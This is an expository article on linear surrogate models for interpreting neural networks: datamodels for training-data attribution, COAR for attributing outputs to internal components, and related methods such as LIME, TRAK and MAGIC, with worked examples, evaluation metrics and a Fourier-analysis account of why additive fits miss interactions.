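# Linear surrogate models of neural networks: from training examples (datamodels) to internal components (COAR)

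## Predicting a model's output from what is left out

A linear surrogate model of a neural network is a weighted sum that researchers fit to imitate the network's output. The network itself has millions or billions of weights, which are numbers set during training on a large collection of examples. Researchers can inspect every weight, but nobody can tell from them why the network labeled a particular photograph "cat". A weighted sum is much easier to read. It has one coefficient for each part that went into the output, and each coefficient estimates how much the output would change without that part.

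The parts can be training examples or components of a single trained network, depending on the question. The surrogate is called a datamodel in the first case and a component attribution in the second. In both cases, the output depends on thousands of parts together, and a part that seems unimportant on its own may matter a good deal once others are missing.

A network's code specifies exactly how its components combine to produce an output. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, accept this as a correct account but find it unhelpful. They want a simple function that predicts the output, at least approximately, for any set of components that might be switched off. Anyone can check such a function by switching off those components and comparing the actual output with the prediction.

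### A network with three components

A component is any part of a network that one chooses to treat as a unit. In an image classifier, it can be a convolution filter, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture to detect one pattern. In a language model, it can be an attention head, which carries information from some words to others. To ablate a component is to override it, usually by setting its weights or its output to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that much earlier research measures a component's importance for a task by the effect of ablating it. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation is not quite removal. The rest of the network still receives numbers from an ablated filter, but not the kind it normally works with, so the measured effect is specific to that override.

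A mask is a row of ones and zeros that marks each component as kept (one) or ablated (zero). The counterfactual output under a given mask is what the model would give without the ablated components.

The experimenter must also choose which output to record. A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The correct-class margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If "cat" scores 7, "dog" scores 2 and every other class scores lower, the margin for a photograph of a cat is 5. A positive margin means that the classifier is right. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, decided against recording only whether the answer was right, because that discards information about the model's confidence and because ordinary linear regression handles yes-or-no outcomes badly.

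Suppose a classifier with three filters is given a photograph of a cat. Filter A responds to fur, and filters B and C both respond to pointed ears.

| Filters kept | Mask (A, B, C) | True margin | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2.25 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 3.25 |
| A and C | 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
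| B and C | 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.75 |
| all | 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5.75 |

The obvious way to measure a filter's contribution is to ablate it alone and record the drop in output, called its leave-one-out effect. Here that effect is 1 for every filter, since the margin falls from 5 to 4 whichever one is ablated, so the three look equally unimportant. But ablating B and C together lowers the margin by 5, while their leave-one-out effects add up to only 2. Either ear filter can compensate for the loss of the other, which ablating one filter at a time does not reveal. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out the same limitation in studies that leave out training examples one at a time.

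Additivity is the assumption that removing a set changes the output by the sum of its members' separate effects. An interaction is whatever part of a joint effect no such sum can express. For the toy network one can write both down exactly, with a, b and c standing for the three entries of the mask:

margin = −1 + a + 4b + 4c − 3bc

The last term is the interaction. It applies only when both ear filters are on, and it cancels most of what the second one would have added. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) show in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that any rule that gives a number for every mask has exactly one expansion of this kind. In general, the expansion includes products of pairs, then triples, and so on up to the product of all the entries. A linear surrogate has only the constant and the single terms, so it predicts that switching on a part always adds the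 same amount, whatever else is present. Heidari and colleagues describe two common ways for this to fail. Parts can be redundant, like B and C, or they can be complementary and do little until they occur together, like the separate facts behind a question that takes several steps of reasoning.

No set of separate effects fits the table. Weights of 1 each for B and C give the correct drop for each single ablation from the full network but the wrong drop for the joint ablation. Weights of 2.5 each give the correct joint drop of 5, but a drop of 2.5 instead of 1 for each single ablation. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the coefficients that minimize the total squared error. If all eight masks count equally, it gives a constant of −0.25, a weight of 1 for A and 2.5 each for B and C, which produce the table's last column. If the fit includes only the full network and the three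 single ablations, it gives a weight of 1 for every filter. A coefficient therefore depends on both the network and the masks used in the fit.

### The recipe

With three filters, it is easy to fill in the whole table. But N components have 2^N masks, so 20 components already have about a million. One of the smaller image classifiers that Shah and colleagues study has 2,306 filters, and its number of masks has 695 digits. The problem is worse for training data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, and testing a single subset requires training a network from scratch.

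A linear function of 2,306 mask entries, on the other hand, has just 2,307 unknown numbers, and a sample of masks can pin those down. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the procedure for training examples, and Shah and colleagues carried it over to components with few changes, under the name COAR (component attribution via regression). It goes like this:

1. Fix one input, say one photograph, and draw many random masks that all have the same share of zeros. For datamodels the setting is the subsampling fraction, the share of training examples that one keeps. For COAR it is the ablation fraction, the share of components that one removes.
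2. Record the counterfactual for each mask. For a datamodel this means training a network on the examples that remain and running it on the photograph. For COAR it means zeroing the chosen components and running the existing network once.
3. Fit a linear function of the mask to the recorded outputs by least squares. Ilyas and colleagues use the lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero, since they expect most training examples to be irrelevant to any given photograph.
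4. Draw fresh masks, record the true outputs for those as well, and compare them with what the fitted function predicts.

The last step checks for overfitting, because a function with thousands of free coefficients can match the masks it was fitted to and still predict poorly on others. The fitted function applies to only one input, so a second photograph needs its own regression, although the same pool of trained networks can supply the outputs for it.

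The recipe does not guarantee that step 4 will go well, so whether a linear function can predict ablations has to be measured. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear function is the wrong form for a network full of non-linear interactions, and that it is unclear in advance why one should predict ablations at all.

### How to score a prediction

The simplest score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and truth. In the toy table every prediction is off by 0.75, so the mean squared error is 0.56. Whether that is small depends on how much the outputs vary. Always guessing the average margin, 2.75, whatever the mask, would give a mean squared error of 3.94. The linear fit reduces that error by 86%, so its R², the share of variance explained, is 0.86. Heidari and colleagues trained models on factual associations with groups of the data left out, then tested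 surrogates on subsets not used to fit them. A linear datamodel reached an R² of 0.579, and one of their own surrogates, which allows for interactions, reached 0.668.

Most of the literature reports correlations instead. The Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and true outputs follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear relation. The rank (Spearman) correlation does the same after replacing each number with its rank. For the toy fit they are 0.93 and 0.98, even though the surrogate is wrong on every row. Both also ignore scale, so multiplying every prediction in the table by ten would leave them unchanged but make the squared error enormous.

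Correlations also make predictions sound more accurate than they are. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, and the predictions reach that share only after the best possible rescaling. A correlation of 0.7 therefore explains 49% of the variance, and the typical error is still 71% of what it would be from always guessing the average. The average correlation of 0.74 that Shah and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 network corresponds to roughly 55% of the variance.

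The usual measure for training data is now the linear datamodeling score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define it as the rank correlation between the predicted outputs and the expected outputs of networks retrained on random training subsets, computed across subsets and averaged over test inputs. Using Pearson correlation instead makes little difference there, since the two versions of the score differed by about 0.02 at most over 220 settings.

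Noise makes a much larger difference. Two training runs on the same examples give somewhat different networks because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. The ratio λ is the variance from this randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset. If one retrains R times per subset and averages the outputs, the measured Pearson correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + λ/R). Vary and colleagues estimate a median λ of 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10. With that λ, a perfect predictor would score about 0.48 against single retrainings and 0.77 against averages of five. A datamodel's middling score may therefore be due mostly to too few retrainings.

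Randomness in training cannot explain COAR's prediction errors, because the network is already trained and zeroing the same filters always gives the same output. If the errors are larger than the chance error of a finite test, either the fit used too few ablations or the components interact in ways that a sum cannot capture.

### Where the method comes from

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. In *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) dealt with scientific simulations that took too much computing time to run freely. They fitted a faster predictor to a limited number of runs and estimated the uncertainty of its predictions. An engineer choosing the shape of a wing, for example, can use such a predictor to assess most designs and run the simulation only for the few that look promising. Ilyas and colleagues say they draw on this tradition,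 which is called surrogate modelling.

The closest forerunner is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain single predictions of any classifier. Each entry of its mask stands for part of the input, either a word in a text or a patch of similar pixels in an image, and a zero deletes the word or greys out the patch. LIME runs the classifier on randomly masked inputs and fits a linear function to the outputs, counting inputs closer to the original more heavily. To keep the explanation short enough to read, it first selects a few words or patches with the lasso, then computes their weights by least squares.

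LIME can help show when an accurate classifier relies on irrelevant words. In one of the LIME paper's examples, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic.

To test the method, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew beforehand which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. A rival procedure that removed features one at a time did substantially worse on decision trees because, as with the two ear filters, changing a single feature often left the prediction unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also note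 that a mask over patches cannot explain some behaviour, such as why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

Predicting the output for untried masks is a harder test than finding the right features. Ilyas and colleagues made prediction the central test in 2022, when they held the input fixed and varied the training set. They argue that training data suits the method better than pixels do, because one can leave an example out of a training set, but it is hard to say what an image without some of its pixels would be. A datamodel also covers a distribution of training subsets, while LIME's fit is typically accurate only close to one input.

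In 2024, two of the datamodels researchers, Ilyas and Mądry, extended masking to a network's internal components with COAR. Zhang and colleagues classify LIME, datamodels and COAR as linear approximations. In one respect, though, COAR is closer to LIME than to datamodels, because a zeroed filter, like a greyed-out image patch, still passes values to the rest of the network, while an omitted training example is absent from training altogether.

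## Datamodels: predicting a network from its training subset

Leaving an image out of a training set is a clean intervention, but every mask requires a full training run. Ilyas and colleagues performed about four million of these runs, using two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite photographs sorted into 62 kinds of land use, such as "port" or "arena". From FMoW they took 21,404 images for training and 3,138 for testing.

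The networks were small enough to train in large numbers. Training one on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on a single graphics processor. The resulting network labeled about 90% of the test images correctly, compared with 93% for a network trained on all the data. Accuracy on FMoW was much lower, at 26% with half the training images and 34% with all of them.

### From random halves to one regression per image

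With a subsampling fraction of 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues drew 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random, trained a new network from scratch on those images alone, and recorded its correct-class margin on every image they wanted to study. The regression needs only the mask and the margins, so the network can then be discarded. They trained 300,000 networks this way for CIFAR-10 and 150,000 for FMoW. They report training 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight processors, so the CIFAR-10 networks would take about a week.

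This leaves two large tables, each with one row per network. The table of masks has a column for each training image, and the table of margins has a column for each target image. Fitting a datamodel for one target image means regressing its column of margins on the whole table of masks. The same 300,000 networks can therefore be used for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, training and test, and adding a target requires another regression but no more training. If the target is itself a training image, the regression uses only the networks trained without it.

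For each target, the fit chooses a constant and one weight per training image so as to minimize

average of (prediction − margin)² + p × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The first term is ordinary least squares and the second is the lasso penalty, with p setting its strength. Ilyas and colleagues picked p separately for each image. They tried 100 values, kept the one that predicted best on 50,000 held-out networks, and refitted on all the networks.

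With 50,000 weights and no penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks overfitted. Its error on fresh subsets was larger than that of a datamodel fitted to only 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

The choice of output matters at least as much. For more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either every network was right or every network was wrong, so correctness doesn't vary and there is nothing to fit. Ilyas and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the same subset and checked whether their outputs followed a bell curve, the ideal case for least squares. The margin passed this test, but the probability of the correct class and the usual training loss (a penalty that grows as that probability falls) both failed it for nearly every image.

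*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* also compares its method with an older estimator, which subtracts the average output of networks that did not train on an example from the average output of those that did. With 100,000 networks and outputs recorded only as right or wrong, the older estimator's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.053 with the true outputs. Switching to margins raised the correlation to 0.213, and then replacing the estimator with the lasso raised it to 0.320.

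### Why the same method scores 0.99 and 0.32

A correlation of 0.320 seems surprisingly low next to datamodels' best-known result. For that result, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of CIFAR-10, trained 100 networks on each half, and averaged the networks' margins. The Pearson correlation between these averages and the datamodels' predictions was above 0.99.

Training noise explains part of the gap. Averaging 100 networks removes nearly all of it, whereas the 0.320 comes from comparing predictions with single networks. At the noise ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues estimate for CIFAR-10, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.48 against single networks. If their estimate carries over to these networks, 0.320 is two thirds of what is attainable. This would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.67 with the noise-free margin, which is respectable but a long way from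 0.99. (The 0.320 also comes from a third of the full pool of networks.)

Pooling also helps explain the 0.99 correlation, which is calculated over many images and subsets together, even though images differ a lot in how easy they are. As an invented example, suppose the average margin varies across images with a standard deviation of 4, while changing the training subset moves the margin of any one image with a standard deviation of 0.5. A "surrogate" that ignores the training subset and always predicts the image's own average would then have a pooled correlation of 0.992. A pooled correlation can therefore be nearly perfect without much information about training subsets. The correlation within each image is the relevant one for additivity. Ilyas and colleagues do report that the linear relation persists within individual images, and they plot three random ones.

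Squared error also needs careful interpretation. Networks trained on the same subset give different outputs, so no function of the mask can have an expected squared error below the variance of those outputs. Ilyas and colleagues calculate this floor and plot the datamodels' error against it as the pool of networks grows. The comparison is sensible, but an error close to the floor is weaker evidence of a good datamodel than it seems, because the noise variance is 3.43 times the signal variance, and always guessing an image's average margin therefore gives an error only 29% above the floor.

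### Removing images on purpose

Random halves are also an easy test because the datamodel was fitted to random halves. People usually want to know what would happen if particular images were missing from an otherwise complete training set, whereas a random half is missing half of all the images.

A datamodel predicts the drop in margin from removing a set of training images by adding up their weights. To test these predictions, Ilyas and colleagues took 300 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from FMoW. For each test image, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, up to 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Some of the removed sets contained the images with the largest datamodel weights, some contained those with the most negative weights, and others were chosen by three rival methods for finding the training images most relevant to a target. They trained 20 networks without each set,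 or 10 for the rival methods' sets on CIFAR-10, and averaged the results.

Predicted and actual effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW, and rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.94. These figures also pool many images, but each data point is now a change in margin, so each image's average margin cancels out. Mixing removals of 10 images with removals of 1,280 still widens the range of effects, which raises the correlation somewhat. However, the correlations were even higher when computed separately for each way of choosing the sets. This is better evidence for additivity than the 0.99, because the test differs so much from the data used to fit the datamodels.

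Ilyas and colleagues also went looking for failures:

- Removing up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, gave more scatter, though the overall correlation stayed high.
- Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight had almost no effect, as predicted.
- Removing images that rival methods rated as harmful to the target gave a lower correlation, but still a high one.
- Predictions for a different and larger architecture, ResNet-18, were somewhat worse than for the networks used in the fit.

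### How few images a prediction depends on

One use of the weights is to estimate how fragile a prediction is. The data support of a test image is the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify it on average, that is, makes the expected margin fall below zero. Finding this set exactly is infeasible because it would require training networks on every possible subset.

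If effects add up, as a linear datamodel assumes, the most damaging set of k images can be found directly by taking the k images with the largest weights. For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 training images, trained 20 networks each time, and interpolated to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. Removing exactly that many images flipped the prediction for only 67% of the test images. After they enlarged each set by a fifth, 92% flipped.

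According to the paper's summary, half of the CIFAR-10 test images depend on fewer than 200 training images in this sense. The body of the paper gives the figure as 250 or less and equates it with 0.4% of the training set, although 0.4% of 50,000 is 200. For a fifth of the test images, fewer than 40 training images were enough, while the best rival method needed more than 600 to flip the same share.

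Mislabeling training images does more damage than removing them. For half of the test images, mislabeling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction. All these numbers are upper bounds, because a smaller set of images that the datamodel ranks too low might have the same effect.

Since the search retrains at every step, it mainly tests whether the datamodel ranks the right training images highest. A faster version relies on additivity instead of retraining. It adds up the largest weights until their sum exceeds the target image's average margin. Ilyas and colleagues found that its estimates correlated highly with those from retraining.

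Training images with large weights also tend to look like the target image, and sometimes they are nearly identical to it. Ilyas and colleagues showed crowd workers each test image next to the training images with the highest weights. For about 10% of the test set, more than half of the workers judged that at least one of those training images showed the same scene, so a network's accuracy on these test images partly reflects memorization of the training set.

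### What the subsampling fraction does to the weights

A weight in a datamodel does not have a fixed meaning, because it depends on how much of the training set the masks keep. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, apply the datamodel recipe to choosing data for a vehicle controller, and they prove a statement that makes the dependence explicit. If every example enters the training set independently with the same probability, the least-squares weight of an example is the average output with it minus the average output without it. The averages run over everything else that might be present, so they change with the probability. (Datamodels keep a fixed number of examples, which for 50,000 images makes little difference.)

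Suppressing duplicate effects can be shown with a target image whose margin rises by 5 if the training set contains at least one of g near-duplicates, with no further gain from extra copies. Each copy then changes the margin only if the other g − 1 are missing. Without a lasso penalty, each copy's weight is therefore 5 × (1 − α)^(g − 1), where α is the subsampling fraction.

| Copies in the group | Weight of each, α = 0.1 | Weight of each, α = 0.5 | Weight of each, α = 0.75 |
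|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

When the training subsets are random halves of the training set, at least one of a group of ten near-duplicates is almost always present. The margin therefore hardly varies with any one of them, and the lasso would set their small weights to zero. With random tenths, the whole group is often missing, so its members get nonzero weights. In one example from Ilyas and colleagues, a datamodel fitted on random tenths finds a set of near-duplicates of the target that the one fitted on random halves does not.

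A small fraction has drawbacks. The weights can overestimate the effect of removing a group from the full training set. The ten weights of 1.94 add up to 19.4, but removing the whole group lowers the margin by only 5. Small training sets also produce weaker networks, and the datamodel describes those networks. At a fraction of 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 72%.

Small fractions also have a statistical drawback. Ilyas and colleagues describe an unusual image that networks classify correctly because of just a few training examples. When each subset leaves out nine tenths of the data, large groups of images appear and disappear from one subset to the next, and the fit spreads their effects over many images instead of isolating the few that matter. Large fractions suit such an image better. For a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky, a large fraction hides nearly every effect, because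 enough other planes always remain in the subset.

They tested this reasoning on a small simulated regression problem in which they knew which examples shared which features. Datamodels fitted at high fractions best predicted the effect of removing rare features, while those fitted at low fractions best predicted the effect of removing common ones. For CIFAR-10, they fitted datamodels at four fractions, using as many as 1.5 million networks at 0.1, and chose among them according to the purpose. The correlations for deliberate removals come from datamodels fitted at a fraction of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on FMoW. They acknowledge that they have no precise theory for choosing the fraction.

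### A common score and a cheaper estimator

Few people can train 300,000 networks, and nobody can train that many large language models. Most later work has therefore tried to estimate the datamodel weights from a handful of trained networks. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) provided an estimator that needs little compute and the test that most of this work now uses.

Nearly every method that assigns scores to training examples treats the importance of a group as the sum of its members' scores. Any such method can therefore predict the output of a network trained on any subset by summing the scores of the examples in that subset, even if the method wasn't designed for prediction. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation introduced in the previous section, measures how good these predictions are. Park and colleagues computed it from 100 random halves of the training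 set and 2,000 test inputs, and averaged the outputs of five networks trained on each half to reduce noise.

The LDS compares subsets for one input at a time, so differences between easy and hard images cannot inflate the score as they can inflate the pooled 0.99. Datamodels do well on this test, as expected, because their weights are fit to exactly this kind of data. Park and colleagues treat them as an "oracle" because they are accurate but usually take too much computation to be practical.

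TRAK uses gradients to avoid most of the retraining that datamodels require. For each example, it computes the gradient of a trained network's output, a list of numbers that describes how the output would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights. Close to the trained weights, the network is approximately a linear function of those weights, so TRAK can treat it as a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) with the gradients as inputs. Statisticians have long had a formula for logistic regression that approximates the effect of leaving out one example without refitting the model.

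A network has millions of weights or more, so TRAK first compresses each gradient with a random projection that roughly preserves the similarity between gradients. It then averages the result over several networks trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues found that TRAK can match datamodels on CIFAR-10 and QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time.

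*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes TRAK's approximations separately and finds that the leave-one-out formula adds little error, while the linear approximation and the random projection can both cause large errors. TRAK therefore does not reproduce the exact ranking of training examples by influence, but it does separate examples with a large influence from those with a small one, which is enough for finding the most influential examples. The main proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, unlike most modern networks, though the experimental results are consistent with them.

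Another way to reduce computation is to compute the scores on a smaller network. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) computed TRAK scores on small networks and tested how well they predicted the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small network was 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the predictions became much worse only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller.

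They also compared language models trained on ten different bodies of text. On a given test, the texts that led to lower loss in models with 760 million parameters mostly did so in models with 57 million parameters too, although the smaller models were trained with 175 times less compute. The match was weaker for the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, on two sets of factual questions (SQuAD and TriviaQA). The effects of training data therefore seem to carry over between model sizes, but an LDS of 0.21 leaves most of the variation unpredicted. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low LDS to the limits of current estimators and to randomness in training.

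### How accurate a sum can be

Low scores like these could mean that additivity fails, that the datamodel's weights are poor estimates, or that the target is too noisy. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates these explanations by fixing everything random about training, including the network's starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the same data always gives the same network. This removes the noise from the target, which is now how this particular network would have turned out with some of its data missing.

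A datamodel's weights can also come from the influence function, the rate at which the output changes as one training example counts for slightly more or less. Earlier methods only approximated this function for deep networks. MAGIC computes it exactly by going backwards through every update of the training run and adding up how each example's contribution affected the final output. The prediction for a reduced training set is the output of the network trained on all the examples minus the sum of the removed examples' influences. This is still a linear function of the mask, which marks the examples that are kept, but its coefficients come from differentiation instead of regression.

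With a random 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a small CIFAR-10 network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. The best earlier method reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and on Gemma-2B the earlier methods were no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the effects accurately, which a rank correlation does not measure. The predictions of the two competing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (another fast approximation of influence), were of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot.

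| Estimator | Task | What it had to predict | Average rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso datamodel, 100,000 networks | CIFAR-10 | margins of single new networks | 0.32 | Ilyas and colleagues |
| TRAK | ImageNet | loss after retraining on random subsets | 0.21 | Khaddaj and colleagues |
| Best method before MAGIC | CIFAR-10 | loss in a repeat of one run without 1% of the data | 0.25 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
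| MAGIC | CIFAR-10 | loss in a repeat of one run without 1% of the data | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B | loss in a repeat of one run without 1% of the data | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |

The rows do not give a fair ranking of the methods. Those compared with MAGIC estimate how networks respond on average, so a test on one particular run puts them at a disadvantage. Noise also differs greatly between tasks. Vary and colleagues put the median ratio of noise to signal at 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI and at 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A perfect predictor would therefore score about 0.92 and 0.85 on these tasks against single retrainings, compared with 0.48 on CIFAR-10. To correct the score for noise, they train at least two networks per subset and estimate the noise from the disagreement between them. This reproduces the usual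 score, which is based on five networks per subset, with between a fifth and a half of the retraining.

Even without noise, two methods can disagree because they measure different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a classifier simple enough to compute each training example's influence exactly. The ranking still changed considerably when they switched the output from the loss to a margin, or gave examples extra weight instead of removing them. A datamodel for average margins and a MAGIC prediction of one network's loss could therefore both be correct but rank different images as most influential.

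*Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, provides some independent support for MAGIC's accuracy. It tests MAGIC and two older methods on GPT-2, with 400 retrainings and 50 test passages, and reports scores comparable to the published ones.

MAGIC is slow for large test sets because each test input needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the network once. One CIFAR-10 image takes about 15 minutes on a single processor, far less than training the 300,000 networks in the datamodel pool. But all 10,000 test images take about 2,500 hours, compared with about 1,400 hours to train the whole pool.

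MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight must not change the influences sharply. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it usually helps to start from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but then the method cannot account for the data used in those steps.

When a small share of the training examples is removed at random, the sum of their separate effects predicts one network's response almost perfectly, so the linear form cannot explain the low scores of earlier methods in this range. MAGIC's score falls as the removed share grows towards 20%. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute this to curvature, meaning that the influence of one example changes once many others are gone.

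Randomly removing examples from a large, repetitive training set is also a fairly weak test of additivity. Heidari and colleagues built a stricter one, in which a network must chain three relations to answer a question and learns different relations from different groups of training data. They divided the data into 24 groups and trained a new network on each of 1,024 combinations of groups. Their surrogate with interactions had 89% lower error than the linear datamodel.

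## What a linear fit captures and what it misses

A linear surrogate can predict badly because it was fitted to too few masks or because no linear model could do better. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) separate these causes by working out the least-squares fit for unlimited masks. That fit has no estimation error, so any remaining error comes from the linear form.

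Their analysis assumes that every mask keeps each part independently with the same probability q. Datamodels and COAR instead use masks that keep a fixed number of parts, and this difference matters for components.

### An expansion without overlaps

The margin of the toy network with one fur filter and two ear filters was exactly −1 + a + 4b + 4c − 3bc. This formula is awkward for judging a linear fit because its terms overlap. bc equals 1 only when b and c both do, so a linear function of b and c can approximate part of it. Least squares therefore gave each ear filter a weight of 2.5 instead of 4.

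Saunshi and colleagues use an expansion whose terms do not overlap. Take a mask m with entries m₁, m₂ and so on, and rescale each entry so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1:

zᵢ = (mᵢ − q) / s, where s = √(q(1 − q))

For any set S of parts, let z_S be the product of the rescaled entries of its members. The empty set gets the constant 1. With N parts there are 2^N such products, and over random masks they satisfy

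average of z_S × z_T = 1 if S and T are the same set, and 0 otherwise

To see why, suppose some part belongs to S but not to T. Its rescaled entry appears exactly once in the product, is independent of the other entries, and averages 0, so the product also averages 0. If S and T are the same, every entry appears squared, and each square averages 1.

A function of the mask is just a list of 2^N outputs, and 2^N uncorrelated products are enough to build any such list. Every output function f therefore has exactly one expansion of the form

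f(m) = sum over all sets S of c_S × z_S, where c_S = average of f(m) × z_S

Mathematicians call the numbers c_S Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of the empty set is the average output. The coefficients of one-member sets are the single effects, those of two-member sets are the pair effects, and so on. Because the products are uncorrelated, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients of all non-empty sets, and each effect contributes its squared coefficient to that variance.

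For the toy network with q = 0.5, the expansion is

margin = 2.75 + 0.5 z_a + 1.25 z_b + 1.25 z_c − 0.75 z_b z_c

The squares of the last four coefficients are 0.25, 1.5625, 1.5625 and 0.5625, which add up to 3.94, the variance of the margin over the eight masks. The pair effect contributes 0.56 to this variance, the same as the mean squared error of the best linear fit.

The lack of overlap also helps when the outputs are noisy. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same expansion to language models, masking words of the input. It reports that an earlier algorithm built on plain products such as bc failed in practice because the overlaps amplified the noise.

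### Why the error equals the weight of the interactions

The agreement between the two values of 0.56 holds in general. With independent masks, the best linear surrogate w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + w_N m_N has

wᵢ = average output with part i − average output without part i

w₀ = average output − q × (sum of the wᵢ)

mean squared error = sum of c_S² over all sets S with two or more members

The proof is short. Since mᵢ = q + s zᵢ, any linear function of the mask can also be written as u₀ + u₁z₁ + … + u_N z_N, with uᵢ = s wᵢ. Subtract it from the expansion of f. The difference has a constant term c_∅ − u₀ (c_∅ being the coefficient of the empty set), a term (cᵢ − uᵢ)zᵢ for every part, and all the products of two or more entries, unchanged. These terms are uncorrelated, so the mean squared error is

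(c_∅ − u₀)² + sum of (cᵢ − uᵢ)² + sum of c_S² over sets with two or more members

The last sum does not depend on u. Setting u₀ = c_∅ and uᵢ = cᵢ makes all the earlier terms zero, so this is the best fit, and the last sum is its error.

We still need cᵢ, the average of f × zᵢ. The entry zᵢ equals (1 − q)/s with probability q and −q/s with probability 1 − q, so cᵢ is q(1 − q)/s times the difference between the average output with part i and the average output without it. Since q(1 − q)/s equals s, dividing cᵢ by s shows that wᵢ is this difference.

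The formula for the weights comes from Li, Li and colleagues' work on vehicle control. It gives the leave-one-out effect of a part, averaged over random choices of which other parts are present. Because the coins are tossed independently, the other parts have the same distribution whether or not part i is present, so the subtraction isolates the effect of part i. In the toy network, an ear filter adds 4 if the other ear filter is off and 1 if it is on, so its weight is 4 − 3q, which is 2.5 at q = 0.5 and 1.3 at q = 0.9. The weight approaches the ordinary leave-one-out effect of 1 only as q approaches 1.

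When the masks are independent, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, the penalty strength divided by 2q(1 − q), and any weight that reaches zero stays there. A given penalty therefore shrinks each weight by nearly three times as much at q = 0.1 as at q = 0.5.

The formula for wᵢ is also the older estimator that did worse than the lasso in the datamodel experiments. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, credit Saunshi and colleagues with proving that the two methods are essentially equivalent in theory, so the gap must come from finite samples. Among 100,000 networks, those trained with a given image and those trained without it also differ by chance in which of the other 49,999 images they were trained on. The subtraction carries the effect of this difference into every weight, while the lasso sets most weights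 to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues describe the same fact geometrically. If each part has its own probability of being kept, the expected output is a smooth function of these N probabilities. The weight wᵢ is the slope of this function in direction i, at the point where all the probabilities equal the sampling rate q. A linear surrogate is thus the tangent plane at that point, and using it to describe the complete network requires extrapolating to the corner where every probability is 1.

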